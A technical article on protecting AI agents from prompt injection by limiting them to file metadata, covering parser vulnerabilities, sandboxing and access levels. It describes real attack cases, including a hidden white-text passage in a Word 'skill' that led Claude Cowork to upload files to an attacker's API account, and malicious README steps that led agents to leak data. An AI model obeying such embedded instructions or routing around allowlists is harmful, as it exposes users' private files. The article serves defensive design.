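# Metadata-only access to untrusted files for AI agents

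## What an agent can know about a file without reading it

Metadata-only access lets an AI agent handle files from strangers without reading them. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It lists a folder, moves a file or sends an email, receives the result as text, and picks the next step. Metadata are facts about a file, such as its size, its type, the account that uploaded it, or a label like "invoice". The model that calls the tools (the acting model) works from this metadata and does not receive the text inside the file. This is meant to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads changes what the model does.

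A good test case is an agent that has to sort 1,000 files in a shared company folder into subfolders and email the invoices to accounting. Anyone with the link can upload to the folder, including suppliers and job applicants outside the company. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same case, an agent that looks for the month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. The paper points out that the obvious design fails because text in one file can make the agent read other files and email them to the attacker.

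The attacker is one of the outsiders. They control the names and contents of the files they upload, but not the user's request, the agent's standing instructions or the tools. They may want to get copies of other files the agent can reach, divert a payment to the wrong bank account, or have documents filed where nobody will look for them, which is serious if the document is a legal notice with a deadline.

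### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user. In Bolin's example, the model calls a tool to read a project's README file, and the file's text becomes another item in the list that makes up the next prompt.

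A model's context is all the text it receives at one step, and text that enters the context tends to stay there. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows too long and the program replaces it with a condensed version. An agent that opens the 1,000 files one after another can therefore still have the text of file 12 in its context when it reaches file 300, so one bad file can affect how the agent handles many good ones.

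The text of a file also reaches the model through the same channel as the instructions. Programming interfaces label this text by role. OpenAI's interface gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and Claude's places tool results inside a message with the user role (Anthropic, *Handle tool calls*). But these labels are only hints that the model has learned to weigh, and no mechanism stops it from acting on a sentence in a file. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the words and word fragments that a model takes as input.

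*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer who passes the user's text separately from the command can guarantee that the engine never runs that text. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C thinks there is a good chance that no fix will ever give the same guarantee.

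### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an attack placed in material the agent retrieves rather than in the user's request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, when the systems at risk were mostly chatbots with search. They found, for instance, that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat while a user had the page open. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide such attacks into two forms. In instruction injection, the model mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction. For example, a PDF in the shared folder contains a request to mail out the contracts, and the agent mails them. In agent data injection, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a record identifier. The agent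 continues the user's task but relies on the forged data, for example by forwarding an invoice because it appears to come from a known supplier.

The most recent figures on how well such attacks work come from web pages, not files. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 38,675 web pages containing injections, 32,187 of which carry text that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. In tests on seven models across 1,024 tasks, injections from the collection achieved the attacker's goal on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks when used word for word. When an automated attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all, the rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81 and 95.41% against the other five.

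For a filing agent, the most relevant attacks are those that had to change something in the application, since that is closer to moving a file or sending an email than slanting an answer is. The rates for these attacks were lower, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. The automated attacker also saw how the agent responded to each attempt. An outsider with only an upload link usually sees less, but could still test attacks privately on the same model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, newer models that appear elsewhere in the study, were not among the seven targets, so these results don't show how well they resist a patient attacker.

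A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested the two abilities separately, and in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked only to look for one.

Developers can lower the risk on the model's side. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises them to deliver third-party content only as tool results, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. Because some injections will still succeed, the guidance also sensibly advises restricting the agent's access to data and actions to limit the damage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that published defences only partly reduce the risk, and that some risk will remain as long as instructions and untrusted content share a context.

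The damage from a successful injection depends on what else the agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch a secret and send it to them. The filing agent has all three because other people's contracts sit in the same folder, outsiders supply the files, and the agent can send email. Willison notes that a request to load an image, or a link for the user to click, can also carry stolen data.

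Removing any one of the trifecta's three parts blocks this kind of theft. The company could give the agent a folder with nothing private in it, or fix accounting's address in ordinary program code so that the agent cannot write to anyone else (and close any other route out). A metadata-only design reduces the agent's exposure to untrusted content. This has an advantage in the folder case because an attacker can cause wrong payments and misfiled documents without the full trifecta, as long as the attacker can influence the agent's choices and the agent can move or forward a file.

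David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a model that has read an outsider's upload to the folder may only upload files, as the outsider can, and may not move the company's documents or write to accounting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the similar principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. So if the acting model is to keep its tools, something else has to read the files.

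### The parser and the model

Before a model can read a PDF, a parser has to turn the file's bytes into text. Programs that show previews and thumbnails also contain parsers. A bug in a parser can let a specially built file run the attacker's code on the machine or leak data from it, even if no language model is involved. An attack on the model itself works through the words in the file, so it works best when the parser extracts them all correctly.

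A defence for one of these targets may not protect the other. Suppose the company runs its PDF converter in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without network access. An attack on the converter now achieves little, but the converter still passes the attacker's text to the agent, which reads it. If the company instead keeps the text of every file away from the agent, the file manager still decodes each PDF to draw its thumbnail, and a bug in that decoder is as dangerous as before.

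Anthropic recommends wrapping third-party text in JSON, a data format with strict rules for quotation marks, so that an attacker cannot close a quote early and break out of the field. A JSON parser always keeps correctly escaped text inside the field, but Choi and colleagues found that language models sometimes read an escaped quotation mark as the end of it.

### Three kinds of metadata

Metadata can also carry an attack, so a designer needs to know who wrote each field's value. The fields fall into three kinds.

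| Kind | Who produces the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-recorded | The system that receives the file | Size in bytes, hash (a fingerprint computed from the bytes), arrival time, internal identifier, version number, the account that logged in to upload |
| Sender-set | Whoever made or sent the file | File name, document title, author, email subject line, photo caption, declared file type |
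| Derived | Software or a model that examines the contents | Detected file type, page count, language, image dimensions, presence of macros, a category label such as "invoice" |

According to AWS's *Working with object metadata*, users of Amazon's storage service S3 cannot modify an object's size, last-modified date or version identifier, but they can set its content type and tags. They can also attach their own name-value pairs, in arbitrary Unicode characters, up to 2 KB in total, or about three hundred words of English. S3 has an operation that fetches an object's metadata without the object, but the response can include this user-written text. We therefore can't judge whether metadata-only access is safe without knowing which fields the agent sees.

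An outsider has some influence over the fields that the receiving system records, too. They can pad a file to any size and choose when to upload it. But they cannot make the system record a false size or put a sentence in a numeric field.

Derived fields are in between. The attacker controls the contents that the value comes from, so they can add pages to raise the page count or make a flyer look like an invoice. How much harm this does depends on the form of the value. A closed value, meaning one from a fixed set or of a strict type (true or false, a date, one of eight categories), cannot contain the attacker's prose. A free-text summary, which is also a derived field, can bring that prose back into the context.

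Metadata fields with similar names can come from different sources. A ZIP archive stores each file's name, modification time and date, and compressed and uncompressed sizes, according to the format description hosted by libzip. Whoever built the archive wrote all of these fields, including the sizes, so they are sender-set. The dates can be wrong even when the sender is honest. Public Object (2024) explains that the format's basic timestamp has no time zone and by convention uses the local time of the sender's computer, so a file that someone in Sydney zips and sends to San Francisco can arrive with a modification time in the future. Many unpacking tools then copy that time onto the extracted file, where it looks like any other timestamp on the disk. S3's last-modified date, by contrast, is receiver-recorded.

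Gmail's internal date for a message can come from Google or from the sender's side, depending on how the message arrived. For ordinary incoming mail, it is the time when Google accepted the message, as pub.dev's *internalDate property* explains. A program that imports mail from another system can have Gmail use the message's Date header instead, which the sender's side writes. This is one of the two options in Google's *InternalDateSource*. An agent that files invoices by date of receipt could therefore file some imported ones under a date that a stranger supplied.

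The sender of an email is even harder to classify. Choi and colleagues treat the subject and body as untrusted but the sender field as trusted, reasoning that the mail service generates it. This is right for an address that the receiving service has authenticated. But the sender can type anything as the display name beside the address, so the display name is as untrusted as the subject line.

A metadata-only design guarantees only that text from inside an outsider's file never enters the acting model's context, so no sentence in that file can redirect the model's tools. The parser is still exposed, because it has to open the file if anyone wants a page count. File names and titles are not covered either, because the attacker can write them. Derived facts can also be false. If a separate model without tools reads each file and returns only yes or no to the question "is this an invoice?", the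 worst a malicious file can do, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe, is get itself marked as an invoice, which the attacker could have managed by uploading a real one. This protects the other files well, but it does not protect the payment, because a convincing fake invoice still goes to accounting, where someone has to notice that the bank details are wrong.

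## Finding and containing the software that opens the file

The filing agent in the shared-folder example can sort a PDF without receiving its text, but several other programs on the company's machines will still decode the file, and a bug in any of them could be dangerous. The first step in a metadata-only design is therefore to find these programs.

### Listing everything that decodes a file

The simplest method is to follow one upload from its arrival to the agent's last action on it, listing each program that interprets its bytes. For the shared folder, the list might look like this.

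| Component | When it runs | What it decodes |
|---|---|---|
| Upload scanner | On arrival | Archives and documents, which it unpacks to look for malware |
| Thumbnailer | After upload, or when someone opens the folder | The first page or a reduced image |
| Preview pane | When an employee selects the file | Part or all of the document |
| Text extractor | Before text goes to a model or a search index | The full text |
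| Metadata extractor | When the agent asks for an author or a page count | The document's structure and embedded fields |
| Image decoder in the model server | When a program sends a picture or a scanned page to a model | Images and video frames |

The scanner, the thumbnailer and the preview pane run without any request from the agent.

Each row can represent many parsers. MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts files to plain text with simple formatting, is a popular first step in language-model pipelines. DepScope's *markitdown* lists 35 dependencies, including separate packages for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, MarkItDown also needs ExifTool, a separately installed program, for image metadata.

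Some parsers don't appear in the agent's package list at all. For example, Haystack, deepset's framework for language-model applications, has a component that sends files over the network to a server running Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that detects file types and extracts text and metadata. The agent's own code contains only the server's web address. Tika also has a component that calls ExifTool and the video library FFmpeg if it finds them on the machine, according to the release notes in Apache Tika's *Release 2.9.4* (2025). A company that installed only Tika may therefore be running ExifTool because another program installed it. Administrators who don't want this have to exclude the Tika component by name.

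Paper inventories miss such cases, so a reviewer should also test the system. They can upload a harmless sample of every accepted format to a copy of the system and check the operating system's audit log to see which processes open each file.

### How much parsing each field needs

An author's name or a page count is stored inside the document, in the document's own format, so even an agent that sees only metadata depends on software that parses the document. Apache Tika's server, for example, has a "Metadata only" endpoint that returns the fields without the text. *Tika Server*, the documentation for version 4, lists it among the parsing endpoints, alongside the one that returns the full text. An agent that asks only for metadata can therefore cause the server to run the same PDF parser, with the same bugs, as a request for the full text.

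Fields differ a great deal in how much parsing they need.

| Parsing needed | Fields | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Size, hash, arrival time, uploading account | Counts or hashes the bytes, or consults its own records |
| First bytes | Basic type, such as PDF, PNG or ZIP | Compares the opening bytes with a list of known markers |
| Header or container | Image dimensions, exact Office type, list of files in an archive | Reads a header, or opens the archive and looks inside |
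| Full parse | Author, title, page count, language, presence of macros | Follows the document's internal structure, often decompressing parts of it |

A hash function handles every byte in the same way whatever the format, so a malicious file has almost no way to exploit it. Checking the first bytes is nearly as simple, but it can't distinguish a Word document from a spreadsheet, because modern Office files are ZIP archives and begin like any other ZIP. A program has to open them to tell them apart. Tika's type detection does this, which is why Tika 4 runs detection in the same isolated processes as parsing. Apache Tika's *Security* lists past flaws in which just detecting the type of a corrupt Office file or a corrupt compressed archive could exhaust memory.

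Getting a page count takes even more work. A PDF's pages are organized in a structure called the page tree, and the same list records a 2018 flaw in which parsing the tree sent PDFBox, the PDF library that Tika uses, into a very long loop. The count also isn't fully reliable, because the page tree contains a total written by the program that made the PDF. Some software reports that total without counting the pages, which makes the page count a sender-set field.

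To limit exposure, a designer should start with the fields at the top of the table. The filing agent needs only the first few bytes to tell PDFs from photographs, and the company can check those in a few lines of code without Tika. The company can also use the hash to skip exact duplicates before any parser runs.

### The Apache Tika flaw, step by step

A flaw in Tika, listed as CVE-2025-66516 in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, shows how a document can attack a system without influencing any model. The attack uses XFA, an older way of storing a fillable form as XML inside a PDF, together with an XML feature called an external entity. An entity is a name that stands for a piece of text, and an external entity takes that text from a file path or a web address. The attack would work on the shared folder as follows.

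1. An outsider uploads a PDF containing an XFA form. The form's XML declares an external entity that points to a file on the company's server, or to an address on its internal network.
2. A program passes the PDF to Tika, and Tika's PDF parser finds the form.
3. The parser hands the form to the XML-reading code in Tika's core package.
4. The vulnerable code expands the entity, which means that it opens the file or contacts the address.
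5. If the entity pointed to a file, the file's text can end up in Tika's output. If it pointed to an address, the machine there receives a request that comes from inside the company's network.

Ubuntu's *USN-8324-1* (2026) says an attacker could steal sensitive information or send malicious requests to internal or third-party servers. An attacker who never sees Tika's output can sometimes use such a request to send out the stolen data. The parser alone therefore has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and outside communication), so restricting the agent's emails to a fixed recipient would not help.

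It is less clear whether a metadata request alone could trigger the bug. The Tika developers' advisory, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), mentions only a crafted XFA file inside a PDF and doesn't distinguish metadata requests from text extraction. Anyone reviewing an old installation should assume both were dangerous.

The flaw was first reported under a different number, CVE-2025-54988, and that report named only Tika's PDF module. The malicious form entered through that module, but the faulty code and its fix were both in the core package. Anyone who upgraded the PDF module but not the core was therefore still vulnerable, as Allison explains in the corrected advisory of December 2025. The first report also omitted the 1.x releases, in which the PDF parser is in a package with a different name.

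| Package | Affected versions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| tika-core | 1.13 to 3.2.1 | Upgrade to 3.2.2 or later |
| tika-parser-pdf-module | 2.0.0 to 3.2.1 | Upgrade to 3.2.2 or later, together with tika-core |
| tika-parsers | 1.13 to 1.28.5 | Leave the 1.x series, and bring tika-core to 3.2.2 or later |

The last row can mislead. The Hacker News' *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516 (CVSS 10.0) Hits Apache Tika, Requires Urgent Patch* lists 2.0.0 as the patched version of tika-parsers, which matches the range in the advisory, but version 2.0.0 of tika-core is vulnerable. A team that upgraded from 1.28.5 to 2.0.0 and stopped there would still be vulnerable.

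Published severity scores for this bug differ, although all use the ten-point CVSS scale. The catalogue's own record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), lists 8.4 next to the label "critical", while OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) lists 9.8 and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) lists 10. The 8.4 assumes a local attack on the machine, while the other two scores assume an attack over a network. GitLab's score also assumes that the damage spreads beyond Tika to other systems. GitLab's assumptions best fit a folder with a public upload link and a converter that can reach internal servers.

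Companies that relied on Ubuntu's packages had to wait for the fix until 27 May 2026, almost six months after the corrected advisory. Version 3.2.2 also has another vulnerability. In July, Allison (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-66755* that an attacker able to place files in certain directories could read other local files through Tika's parser for ISA-Tab, a format for describing biology experiments. The bug affects versions 1.8 to 3.3.1, and 3.3.2 fixes it. A company that sorts invoices doesn't need that parser and can leave out the module that contains it.

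### Flaws in other kinds of component

Software built to handle metadata can still run malicious code from a file. In 2021, a security researcher found that versions 7.44 to 12.23 of ExifTool, which reads and writes metadata, could run code hidden in an image (CVE-2021-22204). Its module for DjVu, a format for scanned documents, filtered text from the file too weakly before passing it to a function that executes text as program code. GCVE (2021) credits the discovery to a researcher in the bug bounty programme of the code-hosting platform GitLab, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers have exploited.

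As Krawetz (2021) understood the case in *CVE-2021-22205?*, GitLab ran uploads through ExifTool to protect its users by stripping the metadata from JPEG photographs, but a DjVu file sent through the same step could run code. ExifTool could open many formats, even though GitLab meant the step only for JPEGs. A designer who lists a component as "reads JPEG metadata" should check which other formats it accepts and disable them.

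ExifTool had a similar problem again in 2026. CVE-2026-3102 affects versions up to 13.49 on macOS, and the dangerous text is in the field that records when the photo was taken. According to Kaspersky's *The ExifTool vulnerability*, the program must run on a Mac and use an option that outputs raw values for other software to read. The longer technical account on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, adds that the program must also copy the date into the file's creation date on disk. ExifTool builds a system command that includes the attacker's text only when all three conditions are met. Merely displaying the date is therefore harmless, but a photo archive that sets each file's date from the picture could meet all three.

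Kaspersky calls this flaw critical, while *CVE-2026-3102* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scores it 2.1 on the newest version of the severity scale and 6.3 on the previous one. The lower scores seem fairer for most users, given how many conditions must hold at once. ExifTool 13.50 fixes the flaw by passing the date to the system command as a separate argument, so nothing in the date can become part of the command. MarkItDown checks that ExifTool is at least version 12.24, which excludes the 2021 flaw but not this one. MarkItDown probably doesn't trigger the newer flaw, because its documentation describes only reading metadata, but a minimum version chosen to exclude one flaw soon goes out of date as others are found.

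Text extractors have had similar bugs. The library pdfminer.six, which MarkItDown depends on, translates the character codes in some PDF fonts using tables stored as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025), a malicious PDF could make the library load a pickle file from outside the library's folder. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1762* (2026) explains that on Windows this file could be on the attacker's server. On Linux and macOS, it had to be on the target machine already, in a place the attacker knew.

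This second requirement usually makes the attack difficult, but OSV mentions an exception much like the shared folder. If a system takes in PDFs from a fixed network location, an outsider could upload the PDF and the pickle file side by side. The developers released a fix in version 20251107, but Sonatype's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026) reports that it was incomplete and that the bug wasn't fully fixed until version 20251230. Reading just the author field would probably not have triggered the bug, because a program needs the font tables only to extract text. Asking a parser for less can therefore reduce the risk, but it rarely removes it.

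The image decoder in the model server is the easiest to overlook, since it runs after every other check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a chain of two bugs in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Error messages from an image library revealed memory addresses, which are normally randomized so that attackers can't predict them. A JPEG 2000 decoder then wrote past the end of its memory, and an attacker who knew the addresses could use this to take control of the server with only a link to a malicious video. The flaw affects only servers that run a video model, from vLLM version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

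A company might have a separate model without tools look at each scanned page and tell the acting model whether it is an invoice. If both models share a server, an attacker who takes over the server through an image can read the acting model's prompts and change its outputs. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so they need separate servers as well.

Previews put the employees' own computers at risk. Microsoft (2025) explains that Windows updates from 14 October 2025 onwards disable File Explorer's preview pane for files from the internet. Previewing a file with HTML tags that pointed to an outside address could leak the user's NTLM hash, a value derived from the password that an attacker can try to crack or reuse. Selecting the file was enough to cause the leak. Windows blocks the preview only if the file has the marker that Windows attaches to downloads, or is in a network location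 that Windows classes as part of the internet. If a synchronisation program copies uploads from the shared folder to an employee's disk without that marker, File Explorer will still preview them.

### Containing the parser

Patching is necessary, but it only fixes flaws that someone has already reported. Apache Tika's developers test each release on about two million files from the web and feed the parsers malformed input to find bugs, but they still write on the project's wiki that "we can't assert that Tika is safe". Tika's *Security Model* tells users to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process, and to run Tika in a sandbox with no network access, resource limits and as few privileges as possible.

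The strictest arrangement uses one short-lived process per file. A controller, ordinary program code that passes data between tools and models, starts a fresh sandbox, gives it a read-only copy of a single file, collects a small result, and destroys the sandbox. If one process handled 1,000 files instead, an attacker who took it over with file 12 could read every later file and falsify the results.

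Tika's built-in isolation is weaker than this. Its server parses files in separate processes so that a crash does not bring down the whole service, but it reuses a fixed pool of them for new files. These processes also have the rights of the user who runs Tika, unless the company restricts them further. Containing a parser that an attacker controls requires operating system restrictions, a container, or a virtual machine.

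The sandbox should have no network connection and contain no secrets. Passwords and access keys are often stored in configuration files or in the settings that a process inherits when it starts, and a parser needs none of them. Cutting the network also blocks access to an easily overlooked internal address from which many cloud machines can obtain temporary credentials. An external entity like the one in the Tika attack could point to that address.

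Different attacks depend on different parts of their surroundings, so no single restriction covers them all.

| Flaw | What the attack relies on | What would block or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Tika, XFA form | Readable files or a network connection | No secrets in the sandbox, no network |
| Tika, ISA-Tab | Other files within reach of the parser | One file per sandbox |
| ExifTool, 2021 and 2026 | Something valuable that the attacker's commands can reach | No secrets, no network, a sandbox destroyed after each file |
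| pdfminer.six | A second file on the machine or on a server | One file per sandbox, no network |
| vLLM | A decoder inside the model server | A separate server for the model that reads files |
| File Explorer preview | A connection from the employee's computer to the attacker's | Previews switched off, outgoing file-sharing connections blocked |

Limits on time and memory protect against the most common kind of bug. More than three quarters of the entries in Tika's list of past flaws are endless loops, exhausted memory or similar failures that stop the service without giving the attacker any data. Compressed files need their own limits, because a small archive can expand until it fills the disk, and an archive can contain other archives. The program should cap the total expanded size, the number of files and the depth of nesting. It should count the bytes as it unpacks them instead of relying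 on the sizes listed in a ZIP archive, because the sender wrote those.

Tika can cap the length of the output and the number of embedded files, but its sandbox does not limit disk use in general. From version 4.3.0, it can limit the temporary files that Tika itself writes, but not those written by the libraries Tika depends on. The company therefore has to set a disk limit outside Tika.

The controller also needs a rule for files that fail. Tika's server returns one error code when all its processes are busy and a different one when a process crashes, runs out of memory or exceeds its time limit. The controller should retry the file if the processes were busy and set it aside if one failed, because a file that has crashed one parser may be an attack. Passing it to another parser with weaker protection would give the attacker a second chance. Tika supplies a fake parser that loops, runs out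 of memory or produces huge output on demand, so developers can check how their system handles each failure.

Memory-safe parsers, written in languages that prevent a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory, would have stopped the overflow in vLLM's image decoder but not the other parser bugs described here. Tika is written mainly in Java, pdfminer.six in Python and ExifTool in Perl, all of which already have this protection. Their bugs came from features that let a document trigger file fetches or commands. A memory-safe parser is still the better choice, but the designer should also disable external entities, calls to other programs and every format that the task doesn't need.

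Even a parser that works correctly can return the attacker's text. When Tika fails on part of a document, it puts the full error message into the metadata, which can include fragments of the document. An agent given all of Tika's metadata could therefore receive sentences from a file whose text it was never meant to see. The controller can prevent this by accepting only closed values, such as a whole number between 1 and 10,000 for the page count.

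The agent should not be able to contact the parser directly. Tika's server does not authenticate requests, and it returns metadata at one address and the full text at another. An agent that can send web requests to the server could therefore request the full text.

### Content disarm and conversion to pixels

An employee will eventually have to open some of these files, at least the ones the controller set aside. Opening the original in an ordinary viewer would expose the employee's computer to anything harmful the sandbox had kept from spreading, so the company can give the employee a rebuilt copy instead.

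Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) takes a file apart, keeps the elements that a policy allows and builds a new file from them. It might keep the text, tables and pictures in a Word invoice and drop the macros, embedded programs and links to outside content. It also decodes and re-encodes each picture, so malformed data aimed at a bug in an image decoder should not survive. In the Tika attack, it would remove the XFA form or rewrite it without the external entity. Unlike a scanner that looks for known malware, CDR does not have to recognise an attack to remove it.

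The CDR program still has to parse the hostile original, so it belongs in a sandbox like any other parser. Rebuilding can also damage legitimate files. Spreadsheets may lose their macros, digital signatures become invalid, and the file's hash changes. The company should record the hash before conversion and keep the original in isolated storage, especially for contracts and legal notices.

Dangerzone goes further. The Freedom of the Press Foundation develops this free tool for people, such as journalists, who often receive documents from strangers. Inside a sandbox without network access, Dangerzone converts the document to a PDF if necessary and renders each page as a grid of pixels. Only the pixels leave the sandbox, and a second step assembles them into a new PDF. The receiving program has almost nothing to parse, and it can check that the amount of data matches the stated width and height.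 An attacker who takes over the first step can make the pages show something false, but the original's macros, scripts and malformed structures cannot reach the new PDF.

Conversion to pixels also discards the author, title and other fields embedded in the document. Counting the page images gives a total that does not depend on one written by the sender, although an attacker who controls the sandbox could still falsify it by adding or removing pages. The new PDF is usually larger and has no selectable text, but Dangerzone can add the text back with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the words from the images.

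Neither method is designed to remove prompt injections. CDR preserves a document's text because readers need it, and an instruction for an AI agent to email the contracts is ordinary text in an allowed paragraph. Rendering to pixels removes some text that was invisible on the page, but visible text stays in the picture, and OCR or a model that accepts images will turn it back into words. An employee can open the rebuilt invoice with little risk to their computer, but the acting model would still read the attacker's instruction in it, so the company has to keep the rebuilt copy out of that model's context too.

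## Deciding whether the task needs the contents

Keeping a file's text away from the acting model only makes sense if the model can still do its task. Some tasks need nothing from inside the file, others need a single fact, and a few need the full text. The designer should decide how much each task needs, because the same agent may remove duplicate files and later have to deal with a contract.

### Five levels of access

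A designer can set the agent's access to a file at one of five levels. Two of them use a reference, a label that stands for stored data. The acting model can pass the label to a tool but cannot read the data.

| Level | What the acting model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | A label for the file, and no facts about it | file-0412 |
| Receiver-recorded metadata | Facts that the receiving system measured or assigned | 84,112 bytes, arrived 3 March |
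| Closed values derived from contents | Answers from a fixed set or of a strict type | Category: invoice |
| Extracted text held by reference | A label for text from the file, which the controller stores | summary-0412 |
| Full text | The words in the file | The invoice itself |

The first two levels don't require a parser, and none of the sender's words reach a model. From the third level on, a parser has to open the file, and a separate model without tools usually has to read it.

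At the fourth level, the acting model still sees none of the text, but the text goes somewhere else, such as the user's screen or an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an email assistant in which a model without tools drafts a reply and the acting model sends it without reading it. An attacker's message can still change the draft, for example by adding instructions aimed at a coworker's assistant.

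Showing the acting model a file name or title that a stranger wrote amounts to full-text access to a few words, so names and titles don't have a separate access level.

The designer can choose the right level by asking whether anything in the file should change what the agent does next. If not, a reference or receiver-recorded metadata is enough, and held text will do if the user wants to read something from the file. If so, and the designer can list the possible answers beforehand, the agent needs only a closed value. It needs the full text when its next step depends on something that nobody could have listed.

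### The lowest level for common tasks

| Task | Lowest level that works | What fails below it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every new upload to a backup drive | Reference only | The agent has no file to give the copying tool |
| Delete exact duplicates | Receiver-recorded metadata (hash) | The agent cannot tell which files match |
| Archive files that arrived over two years ago | Receiver-recorded metadata (arrival time) | The agent cannot tell old files from new ones |
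| Send invoices to accounting | Closed value (category) | Size and arrival time don't distinguish an invoice from a résumé |
| Schedule a meeting that someone requests by email | Closed values (proposed times, length) | The agent knows that someone wrote, but not when they are free |
| Screen résumés against fixed requirements | Closed values (years of experience, degree) | The agent knows nothing about the applicant |
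| Summarise a contract for the user | Extracted text held by reference | The user gets the end date and the price, but not the unusual clause on page 9 |
| Install software by following its setup guide | Full text | The agent does not know the steps |

A small change to a task can change the level of access it needs. Archiving invoices by their printed date needs a closed value from the contents, because an invoice may arrive weeks after that date. Two scans of the same letter have different hashes, so identifying them as duplicates requires some comparison of their contents.

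A company can also reduce the level of access an agent needs by changing how files arrive. If each supplier uploads invoices through a separate account, the agent can send everything from those accounts to the accounting department without learning anything about the contents.

The acting model can have a contract summarized without reading it. It requests a summary, a model without tools reads the whole contract and writes one, and the controller shows it to the user. If the user then says "write to the other side about anything unfair in it", the email depends on clauses that nobody could have listed in advance, so either the acting model must read the contract or the user must write the email.

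The setup guide is the hardest case because the agent's job is to do what the document says. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model without tools convert outside documentation into a formal list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent can then call the functions, but it loses the explanations and examples.

### What a file can do to an agent that reads it

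*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a file theft carried out through a single Word document. The security firm PromptArmor published it in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work. In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file of the kind people share on online forums. The file is disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches Claude how to do a type of task. One passage is in white 1-point type on a white background, with line spacing of 0.1, so a person looking at the page can't see it.

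The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the new skill. Claude read the whole document, including the hidden passage, which contained an instruction to upload the largest file it could find. Cowork ran Claude's commands in a virtual machine that blocked connections to almost every site but allowed Anthropic's API, where anyone can open an account. The hidden passage included the attacker's API key, so the file was uploaded to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described this as a creative workaround for a list of permitted addresses.

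PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 leaked customer records after reading a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either test, so it is unclear how often the attack would work. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* later described a similar theft from Microsoft's agent, which could send emails and Teams messages without approval. That attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.7.

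Metadata-only access would not have helped the Cowork user, who wanted Claude to follow the document. An agent has to read a skill in full to use it, so the protection has to come from another measure, such as blocking uploads to any account but the user's own. But PromptArmor notes that an ordinary document could have contained the same passage. If that document were an invoice to file, the agent would have lost little by not reading it.

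PromptArmor also found that if Claude tried to read a text file with a name ending in .pdf, the file could cause errors in the rest of the conversation. One such upload might stop a run of 1,000 files. Checking the first few bytes would catch the file before the agent opened it.

A visible instruction can still escape notice. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, added malicious steps to 500 real README files, the guides that explain how to install and use a software project. The steps resembled normal setup work, such as copying a file to a server. The researchers gave samples of these files to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server.

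The paper reports a success rate of up to 85%. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports about 91% for instructions placed two links away from the README. Instructions to email the private file succeeded in one or two of every seven trials, compared with at least four of seven for instructions to copy it to a server. This is mildly reassuring for the filing agent, which can send email but has no command line, although seven trials is a small sample and Sonnet 3.7 is an old model.

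Kao and colleagues also gave 15 people three of the altered files each and asked them to suggest ways to make the text clearer. None of them identified the malicious instruction. Because they weren't asked to look for attacks, this shows what casual readers miss but is weak evidence about how security reviewers would do. Neither 12 rule-based scanners nor 6 language models could reliably find the instructions without raising too many false alarms, partly because legitimate READMEs also contain many commands and file paths.

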